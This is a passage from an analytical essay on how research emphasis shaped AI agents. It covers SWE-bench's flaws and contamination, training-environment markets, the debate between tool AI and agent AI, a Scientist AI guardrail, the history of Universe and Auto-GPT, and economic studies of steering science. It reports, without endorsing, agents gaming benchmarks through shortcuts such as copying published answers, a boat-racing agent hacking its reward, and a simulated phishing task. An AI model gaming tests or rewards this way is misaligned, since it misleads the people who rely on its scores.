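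The money may also affect researchers who don't work on agents. Todd writes that the price of renting AI chips had been falling by around 30% a year but then rose by 30% in four months. He wonders whether Claude Code and Cowork, its counterpart for office work, are the cause, since they can do an hour's worth of coding for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. If demand from agents keeps prices up, a university group that rents chips to study something else can run fewer experiments, even if none of its members leaves to work on agents.

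### SWE-bench as a target

A benchmark can attract research effort without paying anyone, because it gives researchers a way to compare methods, and a high score brings publicity and customers. *SWE-bench* took 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. When the benchmark appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

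Many SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers moved to the new set quickly, and by mid-November its leaderboard had as many entries as the older one for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench.

Martinez and Franch (2026) found in *What's in a Benchmark?* that the two leaderboards together had 212 entries from 77 submitters by September 2025. Half of the entries came from industry and 67 from universities working without companies. Of the 45 companies or groups of companies, 24 had fewer than 50 employees. The best score on Verified was 76.8%. The number of entries exaggerates the variety, since many submitters entered the same agent with different language models. By Martinez and Franch's figures, there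 were 88 distinct approaches, which is still a large number for a few hundred bug fixes in the same twelve projects. However, leaderboards omit the work of laboratories that test their models privately.

So the effort was real, and scores rose enormously. They are a less reliable measure of what the effort achieved.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out why. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used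 another name failed.

Those flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The leading models were therefore close to the highest legitimate score, and slow progress on the benchmark didn't mean coding ability had stopped improving.

There was also an error that raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and models had learned some of them in training. Given only a short hint about one problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the project developers' exact fix. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced details they could have known only from seeing the material before. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

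Scores also depend on the surrounding software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and limits on model output in February 2026, after which retested models did significantly better. Some of the improvement between scores from before and after that month therefore came from the testing setup rather than the models.

Even a fix that passes the automatic tests fairly can fall short of what a project would accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 fixes written by AI and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, without saying which came from AI. The human fixes were a check on how strict the reviewers were. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so METR measured the models against that standard. Even then, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their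 score from the automatic tests, and the reviewers would have rejected roughly half the fixes that passed. Some of the rejected fixes had untidy code, and others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

METR points out that the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so better instructions might close much of the gap. It also found that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If that is right, agents were getting better at passing tests faster than at writing acceptable software. The evidence is weak, however, and the difference mostly disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at release.

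The choice of problems limits the benchmark further. Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, considered it one of the best public tests of coding agents but found that it mostly covers simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Great skill at these fixes may not carry over to designing a new program.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same thing happened there, but faster, with the best score rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its advice on 8 July 2026, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

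By OpenAI's more cautious count, 27.4% of the tasks were faulty and 72.6% were sound. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some faulty tasks, which account for at least 7.7 points of its score. This is partly because some tests accepted incomplete work.

Agents can also get good scores in ways that no one intended. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. In one task, the agent had to find an efficient way to sort numbers, and the best answer was already public. The agent wrote down the published answer and received full marks, with no sign in the record that it had searched for its own solution. On a benchmark of scientific problems, 67% of the records contained evidence of such shortcuts. Where scores with and without the shortcut could be compared, the shortcut added between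 0.45 and 1.00 to a score out of 1. This comparison was possible only in some cases, so it doesn't show how inflated a typical score is.

### The market for training environments

Besides trying to raise its agent's score on a public benchmark, a company that wants the agent to improve at a job can buy a private set of similar tasks and train on them. Anthropic reportedly considered spending over $1 billion on this in a year.

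At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that using each task in training takes about $2,400 of compute, so using them all would take another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. The upper figure is hard to believe, since it is well over half of OpenAI's projected research compute budget for 2026. But even at the lower figure, buying environments commits more than twice the contract price to agents.

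This market also has the features that make crowding wasteful. Coding and office work have the most customers, so developers have the most reason to build new environments for them. Laboratories don't share the environments they buy, and several may be paying for nearly identical imitations of the same spreadsheet program. Their models could all get better at using spreadsheets but no better at tasks that can't be checked automatically.

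Spending reflects what developers hope to achieve. They may discuss a budget but never sign a contract, and many tasks in a large collection of environments may be too easy, too hard or open to cheating. Even with good tasks, it is unclear whether a model that practises on a simulated accounting program gets better at accounting generally or just at using that program.

### Government programmes

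Governments have mostly tried to increase demand for agents. In August 2025, China's State Council published guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The guidelines set targets for adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

A target like this gives Chinese companies reason to expect a large market, and by Acemoglu's reasoning they should direct more invention towards it. The target doesn't specify how capable the agents must be. Because it groups agents with smart devices, officials could also meet much of it through sales of phones with a simple assistant. If local governments and companies compete to report high adoption, they may choose a cheap agent that works today over research on a better one.

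The United States has put more emphasis on making agents work together safely. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led technical standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Identity matters because a bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. With a shared standard, banks and developers would not each have to invent their own way to check this.

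Standards can enlarge the market without making any model more capable. They can also redirect effort, since developers who no longer have to build their own connections to many websites can work on something else. The size of these effects will depend on whether companies adopt the standards.

Hopenhayn and Squintani recommend that public money support the research lines that pay private companies least. Adoption targets do the reverse, because they make an already popular line more popular. A government might still want such targets if it expects large benefits for the rest of the economy, but then its reason is wider use of agents rather than faster research.

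### Whether anyone can steer the field

Some researchers would prefer AI to be less autonomous, but they disagree with others about whether incentives allow this. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI", which would work like an online map that proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would prevail over tools regardless of what researchers preferred.

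Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage over tools, because a person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, and people are slow and expensive. Branwen also argues that training a system to act should make it more intelligent, and better even at answering questions, because a system that can take actions can also choose which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and when to stop.

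Todd's prices show how strong the economic pressure could become. If an agent does an hour's work for $0.30, and a programmer who costs $30 an hour spends 12 minutes checking it, the check costs $6, twenty times as much as the work. A company therefore has a strong incentive to drop the check as soon as it safely can. But the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, and bad code can cost a company far more than $6. For the models in that study, released in 2024 and 2025, paying a person to review the finished work still made sense, but paying one to approve every step was already much harder to justify.

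Branwen's claim about intelligence has good support in programming, where an agent that runs its own tests can correct mistakes that a single answer would contain. The advantage is less clear for questions where acting provides no useful feedback. Branwen's conclusion also assumes that the company using an agent doesn't pay for most of the harm it causes. If courts or regulators made sellers pay for an agent's mistakes, the version with a human check might be cheaper.

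Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which AI does nearly everything, but no single agent has broad goals of its own. People would use many AI services, each with a limited job, including some that develop new services. One might design a circuit, a second test it and a third estimate its cost. Drexler allows some of these services to be agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. A coding agent that repairs a calendar program and then stops fits this description, so the growth of agents since 2023 doesn't refute him.

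His model requires that a collection of limited services can keep up with a more unified system. The products on sale so far give mixed evidence on this. Companies mostly give agents specific jobs with an end, but the same general model usually does all of them, because skills learned for one job often help with another. Longer jobs also make it less clear what counts as a limited service. "Fix this bug" and "run this department until December" both have an end, but an agent doing the second would have to make plans, gather resources and deal with people who get in its way.

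Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, goes further than Drexler and wants to build powerful AI with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One forms theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both track uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer reflects all of them. The system would learn to explain the world, whereas current agents learn to produce results that people or automatic graders reward.

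Bengio's proposal might survive the competition that Branwen describes if a Scientist AI were used as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, which is one of its suggested uses. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. Companies could then keep their agents and buy the guardrail. The guardrail would work only if the Scientist AI understood the situation about as well as the agent did, since otherwise it would miss dangers that the agent could foresee. Building the Scientist AI might therefore cost nearly as much as building the agent.

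Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a simple scaffold that repeatedly asks it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, then carries out the answers. If such a scaffold made money, somebody would probably build it. Keeping the system non-agentic therefore requires controlling how people use it as well as training it differently.

The 2025 paper presents a design and a research plan. It has no trained Scientist AI to compare with an agent, so it can't show whether the approach would be competitive. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the approach with about $30 million from donors. That is around 3% of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments in one year.

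## Earlier pushes for agents and what came of them

Large numbers of AI developers have turned to agents three times in the past decade. The agents they built in 2016 and 2023 were poor at real work, but since late 2024 agents have been good enough to sell. Enthusiasm was high every time, so it can't explain the improvement by itself.

### Learning to use a computer from scratch

OpenAI began in December 2015 with a billion dollars of backing, MIT Technology Review reported. In 2016 it released Gym, a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. In every task, the agent submitted an action and received a new observation and a reward. That December OpenAI released Universe, which extended the idea to almost any software. Universe ran a program in a sealed container, sent the agent the pixels on the screen, and passed the agent's keystrokes and mouse clicks back to the program. According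 to OpenAI's documentation, Universe launched with over 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and small web tasks. Only a few hundred of them had a reward to learn from.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told MIT Technology Review that the most important result would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Scientific American (2016) that a shared platform "will accelerate everyone". Jack Clark, also at OpenAI, suggested in the newsletter *Import AI* (2016) that the strategic contest in AI was moving from datasets to environments and computing power, a description that fits 2025 much better than 2017.

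The web tasks belonged to *World of Bits*, a project in which Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers write tasks and demonstrate them on real websites. The researchers saved copies of the sites so that agents could practise offline. Agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning completed a range of these tasks, and OpenAI's starter agent solved several Universe environments.

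The effort never produced a general-purpose agent. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, recalled in an interview that the team had tried to train one agent on many environments at once. According to the summary in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, the system was unwieldy and the models didn't generalise. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, had described the same weakness at launch. He said a network that had learned to navigate a 3D maze was completely lost if someone changed the maze's colour.

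Some of the problems were with engineering. Universe ran in real time, so a game carried on whether or not the agent had chosen its next move. According to the documentation, a learning agent can't take "thinking breaks". OpenAI later replaced Universe with *Gym Retro*, which connects agents to about 1,000 classic video games and reads rewards from the game's memory. Gym Retro was tidier but didn't include the websites that Universe had offered.

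Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web agent at OpenAI, thinks the project's deeper problem was that it came "way too early", as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An agent that starts out hitting keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and in his view "you have to get the language model first".

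Some arithmetic shows how bad the problem was. Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row, and each screen offers 50 places to click. An agent that clicks at random succeeds about once in $50^{10}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{17}$. At one attempt a second, it would wait about three billion years for its first reward. If $p$ is the chance of a correct action at each step, and one mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing a task of $n$ steps is

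$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

| Chance of a correct action | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random clicking) | 1 in $10^{17}$ | effectively never |
| 80% | 11% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that can detect and undo a mistake. Training on millions of web pages also gives a model some information about what a "Depart" box is for. If that is enough for it to get each step right 80% of the time, about one attempt in nine succeeds, and reinforcement learning has successful attempts to reinforce.

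Human demonstrations can also supply the missing knowledge that language pretraining provides. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022) combined reinforcement learning with a large collection of demonstrations and reached human-level average performance on MiniWoB++, an enlarged version of the small World of Bits tasks. But people had to record the demonstrations specifically for those tasks, whereas the text that language models learn from already existed.

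Karpathy was judging his own project eight years later, when he knew the outcome. OpenAI's decision to disband its robotics team, which became public in 2021, is better evidence because it came before agents built on language models had succeeded. Analytics India Magazine quotes Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who ran the team and disbanded it, as saying that pretraining gave a model "100x cheaper IQ points" than reinforcement learning on self-generated data. He also said that robotics lacked data, so the decision wasn't purely a judgment about agents.

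The early emphasis on agents may even have slowed progress. Karpathy called the field's years of work on games a misstep, and according to TeamDay, Schulman thinks that with full hindsight a few people could have built something near the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If both are right, some of the people building game environments could instead have been building the language models that agents turned out to need, though nobody knew this in 2016.

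The work still produced useful results. Schulman's PPO (proximal policy optimisation), developed during this period of research on games and simulated robots, later became the standard algorithm for training chatbots on human ratings. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Yang (2022), in *World of Bits*, names that project as a core inspiration for WebShop, a simulated shop for testing language agents. WebArena, a later benchmark, used WebShop's product data. In a well-known early case of reward hacking from Universe, now in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets because it scored points for hitting them but not for finishing the race.

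### The agents of 2023

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the video-game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT. A user gave the program a goal, and it repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to split the goal into smaller tasks, choose an action such as a web search, and look at the result. Auto-GPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. BabyAGI, a short program by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list, using one prompt to do the top task, another to add new tasks, and a third to put the list in order.

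*Managing risks of our own work*, by ARC Evals (now METR), reports that Richards was partly inspired by the document OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the team's safety tests of agents. ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, since the agent toolkit LangChain predated ARC Evals' own publications. This fits Christiano's view that several people had the idea independently.

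These projects drew a lot of attention but had very little money. Auto-GPT's parent company did not raise its $12 million until October 2023, after the excitement had peaked. Users paid OpenAI for every step, at $0.03 or more per 1,000 tokens of input (about 750 words). An agent that reread 4,000 tokens at each of 100 steps therefore cost at least $12 for input alone, whether or not it succeeded.

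Auto-GPT often didn't work. When Will Knight tested it for Wired by asking for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. Users also complained that it got stuck in loops. This happened partly because GPT-4 could read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the program lost track of what it had already tried and repeated it.

Researchers measured the same weakness more carefully. *WebArena* (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. It included 812 tasks and used programs to check the results. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from that autumn, cites an earlier figure of 10.59% for the agent.

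In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps before getting stuck. In one simulated phishing attack on a volunteer, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name.

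Each agent had only one attempt at each task, which is a harsh test. A reader of ARC's report tried a similar version of one task, finding new employees' email addresses, with a publicly available browser agent, which succeeded in about 20 minutes. But *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes a programmer who wrote a separate agent and reproduced ARC's results, so the failures weren't just caused by ARC's software.

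GPT-4's limits only partly explain the low scores. *WebOperator* (2025) compiles WebArena scores, which range from 15.0% to 35.5% for agents using the original GPT-4 and from 19.2% to 53.0% for those using its successor, GPT-4o. Better software more than doubled the score with much the same model, so an overhang did exist in 2023. Some of this gain may be narrow, because WebArena's tasks come from only 241 templates and fixing a failure on one task often fixes it on two or three others. ScribeAgent, the agent that scored 53.0%, also included a model trained on records of people working on the web, so its lead isn't due to scaffolding alone.

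Auto-GPT mattered much less than its popularity suggested, but coding agents still use the same basic design as ARC's agents, a loop of action and result. WebArena became a standard test, and ARC's team went on to develop the time-horizon metric.

Kinniment and colleagues also predicted that fine-tuning existing models could produce "substantially more competent agents", even if the training wasn't aimed at the paper's tasks.

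### Training for the job

Developers began acting on that idea in public in late 2024.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases a Claude 3.5 Sonnet that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard |
| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator, a web-browsing agent |
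| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code; OpenAI releases deep research, an agent trained on browsing tasks |
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex, first as a command-line tool and then as a cloud service |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents |
| March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4, with computer use built in |

Anthropic's October 2024 release had almost the same interface as Universe, with pixels as input and clicks and keystrokes as output, but it used a language model to choose the actions.

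The results were also quite different. OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator scored 58.1% on WebArena, four times the 2023 figure. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 49% for the October 2024 Claude, and the best score had reached 80.9% by early 2026. By March 2026, Codex had more than two million weekly users.

Karpathy's view of agents has changed quickly. In October 2025 he told Patel that he used Claude and Codex every day, but that agents couldn't yet do an employee's job and that fixing this would take about a decade. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he had reached a tipping point in December, two months after that interview. Both statements can be true, because an agent can take over most of a programmer's typing well before it can replace the programmer. Willison (2025) pointed out that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern, a stricter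 definition than the one that had led Willison to call 2025 the year of agents.

Training on tasks hasn't worked equally well for everyone, despite the industry's enthusiasm for it in 2025. Ross Taylor, a researcher interviewed by Interconnects, said that most open research on reasoning since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 had been unhelpful, because researchers lacked the computing power to see what mattered, including the effect of the underlying model. He also thought people were generally building the wrong training environments, such as puzzles and games, and should instead start from the new ability they wanted a model to have.

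### Was the base model the missing input?

| | 2016–2017 | 2023 | Since late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pushed | OpenAI and a few academics | Independent programmers, then start-ups and academics | Every leading developer |
| Main resource | Research staff | Public attention | Billions of dollars and large amounts of compute |
| Starting point | Little or no prior knowledge | GPT-4, a chat model | Stronger language models |
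| Training on agent tasks | Yes | Very little | Yes, at scale |
| Capability | Simple games and small web tasks | 14% on WebArena | 58% on WebArena by January 2025; coding products in wide use |

The simplest account that fits this table is that agents needed a capable base model and training on agent tasks, and only the latest push had both. Universe provided training on agent tasks but lacked a capable base model. Auto-GPT had a reasonably good model, but almost nobody outside the large laboratories could train it. The step-by-step arithmetic supports this account because it explains why training was hopeless when it started from random clicking but became practical once models were right most of the time.

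Christiano's idea of an overhang, in which a thinly funded field has easy improvements waiting, holds only if the field's other inputs are already in place. In 2016, few people had worked on agents that used websites, so by his reasoning there should have been many easy improvements. There were few, because they depended on a model that didn't exist.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, concludes from this history that capabilities tend to come quickly, without too much extra work, once the groundwork exists. If so, the emphasis on agents since 2024 may have brought their success forward by only a few months. But he adds that focused effort can achieve a lot beyond the baseline, even if it later stalls. Developers have also spent heavily on training environments, which suggests the extra work was considerable.

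These three pushes aren't strong evidence about causes, because they differed in models, money, computing power and training methods, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of four differences. Emphasis also took different forms, from thousands of people starring a project on GitHub to a billion-dollar budget, so "high emphasis" in 2023 and in 2025 may have little in common. Better models also attracted effort, as when the release of GPT-4 led to Auto-GPT.

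The choice of cases matters just as much, since these are the ones whose outcomes people remember. Adept, a start-up founded in 2022 to build agents that operate office software, had language models, a plan to train them on computer use and about $415 million from investors. By mid-2024 its chief executive had left for Amazon, and Adept had no widely used product. Adding Adept to the table would make the recipe of a language model plus training look less reliable. Adding DeepMind's Go-playing systems of 2016 and 2017 would make the language model look less necessary, since they beat the best human players without one. However, Go has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, which tasks on a website lack.

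It is also easy to say afterwards that an attempt came "too early", because that explanation fits any failure that somebody later turns into a success. Kinniment and colleagues' remark about fine-tuning is stronger evidence than the retrospectives because they made it in 2023, before the results were known. The most useful missing evidence is how well GPT-4 would have performed if it had been trained on agent tasks that year. If it had come close to the agents of 2025, the delay would have been due mainly to a lack of emphasis on agent training. If it had stayed near 14% on WebArena, developers would have had to wait for a better model anyway.

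## What studies of other sciences show about steering research

Three pushes for agents are too few to isolate the effect of emphasis, but other sciences have had thousands of smaller pushes through grants, prizes and wartime budgets. Economists have compared the people and topics that received this support with similar ones that didn't, and a few of these comparisons are close to experiments.

### The price of a new topic

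The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets most scientists propose their own projects. It also holds targeted competitions, each with roughly $2–3 million set aside for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction.

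Myers paired every scientist with every competition, about 20.2 million pairs, and looked at who applied. An algorithm scored how closely each competition matched the scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared often in both. Some scientists applied for a small sum close to their own work, while others applied for a larger sum further from it. Myers inferred from these choices how much money makes up for a given change of subject.

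Scientists' decisions to enter a competition depended much more on how close it was to their earlier work than on the prize money. On average, a scientist had a 0.055% chance of entering any given competition. In one version of Myers's estimates, this chance rose by 0.175 percentage points if the competition was one standard deviation closer to the scientist's earlier work, and by 0.041 points if the prize money was one standard deviation larger.

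A scientist needed about four times as much expected grant money to accept a project one standard deviation further from their current work. An early abstract, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change of subject. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, an easy next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also tested in monkeys.

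Larger changes of research direction cost more. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a 30% change, which is common in the data, takes about $4 million in expected funds. A scientist with an even chance of winning would therefore want a grant of about $8 million, far more than the NIH usually awards.

Myers also checked whether winning a targeted grant changes what a scientist goes on to study. Winners and losers normally differ in ability, so Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good. At the NIH, specialists in one branch of science score each proposal, but the money comes from an institute devoted to a disease, such as the National Cancer Institute. Some institutes can fund more of their proposals than others in a given year, so an equally good proposal may be funded at one and rejected at another. The winners published more than the losers,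 and their papers were closer to the target topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The NIH didn't choose its subjects at random, which makes the estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to switch subjects less reliable. Staff told Myers that they use targeted competitions to fill gaps in what the agency funds. If scientists had neglected those subjects because they disliked them, some of the money compensated them for that, and switching itself costs less than the estimate suggests. Requests from Congress may bias the estimate in the opposite direction, since they tend to favour diseases with good scientific prospects.

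Myers concluded that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. But in the appendix, after controlling for the project, the applicant and the funding group, Myers found that targeted and ordinary grants raised a measure of journal prestige by the same amount.

### Prizes and newcomers

A prize can change a field's direction even though most of the scientists who follow receive no money from it. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. They then matched each prizewinning topic with five topics in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown similarly in papers, citations and number of scientists over the ten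 years before the prize.

The prizewinning topics pulled ahead in the year after the award and were still gaining a decade later.

| Ten years after the prize | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists who kept publishing on the topic | 55% |
| Newcomers to the topic | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from the discipline | 47% |

Growth was faster when the prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. Grants don't seem to explain the growth, since Jin and colleagues found that funding for 2,853 NIH-funded topics was the same before and after the prize.

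Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper, which helps explain why so many scientists joined a topic after someone else won a medal, even though Myers found that scientists want $1 million a year to change topic slightly. A doctoral student has no laboratory to refit and little expertise to abandon, so joining a new topic is hardly harder than joining an old one. A field can therefore change direction through recruitment even if its established members barely change what they study.

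Jin and colleagues rightly describe their test as non-causal. Prize committee members know their fields, and they may honour a topic because they can tell it is about to grow quickly, even if its past ten years of growth don't show this. It is similarly hard to tell whether the turn to agents caused progress in AI capabilities or followed from signs that progress was coming.

The comparison also can't distinguish researchers who are new to the discipline from those who moved between topics. Suppose a prizewinning topic and its five matched topics have 100 researchers each, and four people leave each matched topic for the prizewinning one. The prizewinning topic now has 120 researchers and the others have 96 each, a lead of 25%, although the total number of researchers hasn't changed. The study is therefore decent evidence that prestige affects the direction of research, but almost no evidence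 about its pace.

### What extra money buys

The best evidence on pace uses the same luck in NIH budgets. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compares areas of research that happened to receive more money with areas whose proposals were about as good but whose institutes had less to spend, to see whether the extra money led to more patents by private companies. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of an early version of the study, reports 3.1 additional patents in the area for every extra $10 million. Later versions put the number somewhat lower.

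This is a fairly clean estimate of the effect of added funding. An emphasis on agents is partly different, because it also takes researchers away from other work. Counting patents also gives a minor variation on a drug the same weight as a new drug. And the estimate doesn't show whether companies would have made the same inventions five years later anyway, which Christiano's argument about clawback depends on.

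A much larger push came during the Second World War, when the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development funded applied research, including work on weapons and medical treatments. The government closed the office after the war. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on every invention the office funded to compare places and technologies that had received more of its support with those that had received less. The funding helped create clusters of high-technology companies, and its effects on invention, new businesses and employment lasted until at least the 1970s. It also permanently shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the office had funded.

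Here an early push started growth that continued after the funding stopped. Gross and Sampat attribute this to companies and skilled workers gathering where others already were, and to growth leading to more growth. If they are right, the wartime programme is a good example of the momentum that Christiano doubted. In his terms, the clawback in those places was negative.

This evidence has weaknesses. The office had good reason to give contracts to the strongest laboratories and the most promising technologies, some of which would have flourished without it. The armed forces also kept buying advanced technology during the Cold War, so the push didn't end completely in 1945. A cluster may have grown by attracting people from elsewhere, in which case the local gain overstates the national one. That objection doesn't apply to the shift in the direction of American invention, but the direction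 could change without any change in the total. Gross and Sampat warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that there are limits to generalising from the war to other settings.

Scale may explain why the wartime programme's effects lasted longer than the four to five years Myers found. A competition worth $2–3 million pays for some projects, and when they end, the scientists still have their old equipment, colleagues and interests. The wartime programme was large enough to change the scientists' surroundings, so an engineer leaving one radar laboratory could find a job at another company nearby. Spending on agents is closer to the wartime programme in scale. Whether its effects last as long depends on how much of it goes into things that would remain if interest in agents faded, such as chips, trained people and companies with customers.

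### The cost of racing

Emphasis can also lower the quality of the work it attracts. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive is unusually good for studying competition because it records standard measures of quality, such as how sharp each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Clancy writes in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that scientists also report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, so economists can see how many teams were working on the same protein.

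Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study how scientists decide when to publish a protein structure. Another few months of work would improve the structure but would also give a rival time to publish first. The most promising proteins attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush those structures the most. They find that structures that looked more promising in advance drew more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

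To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to work out, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, and since difficulty should affect everyone, racing is the more likely cause. This comparison isn't perfect either, as those scientists may differ in equipment or habits. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. This almost sixfold range leaves the size of the effect much less certain than its direction.

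This makes pace harder to measure. Structures are published earlier, so a graph of completed structures would show an acceleration. If another team then has to redo a poor structure, the extra work cancels some of that gain, which is a small-scale example of clawback.

Scientists who lose a race to publish are penalized less than many of them fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams whose rivals published first were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Economic models of crowding often assume that the first team gets the whole reward. When losing teams also get some reward, each team has less reason to rush, but joining a crowded race is also less risky, so too many teams may still choose the same problem.

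### Machine learning's own record

Funders have also steered machine learning. After enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed in the 1980s, government agencies introduced shared benchmarks to better judge what their grants were achieving. These benchmarks later became the field's main way of measuring progress. The practice outlasted the programmes that started it, perhaps because a common test was useful to researchers as well as to officials.

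*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) gives this history and then measures how far researchers had concentrated on the same datasets. It uses Papers With Code, a public catalogue, to follow 133 research tasks, such as sentiment analysis, in 26,691 papers. For each task it calculates a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 when every paper uses the same one.

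$$G = \frac{\text{average difference in use between two datasets}}{2 \times \text{average use of a dataset}}$$

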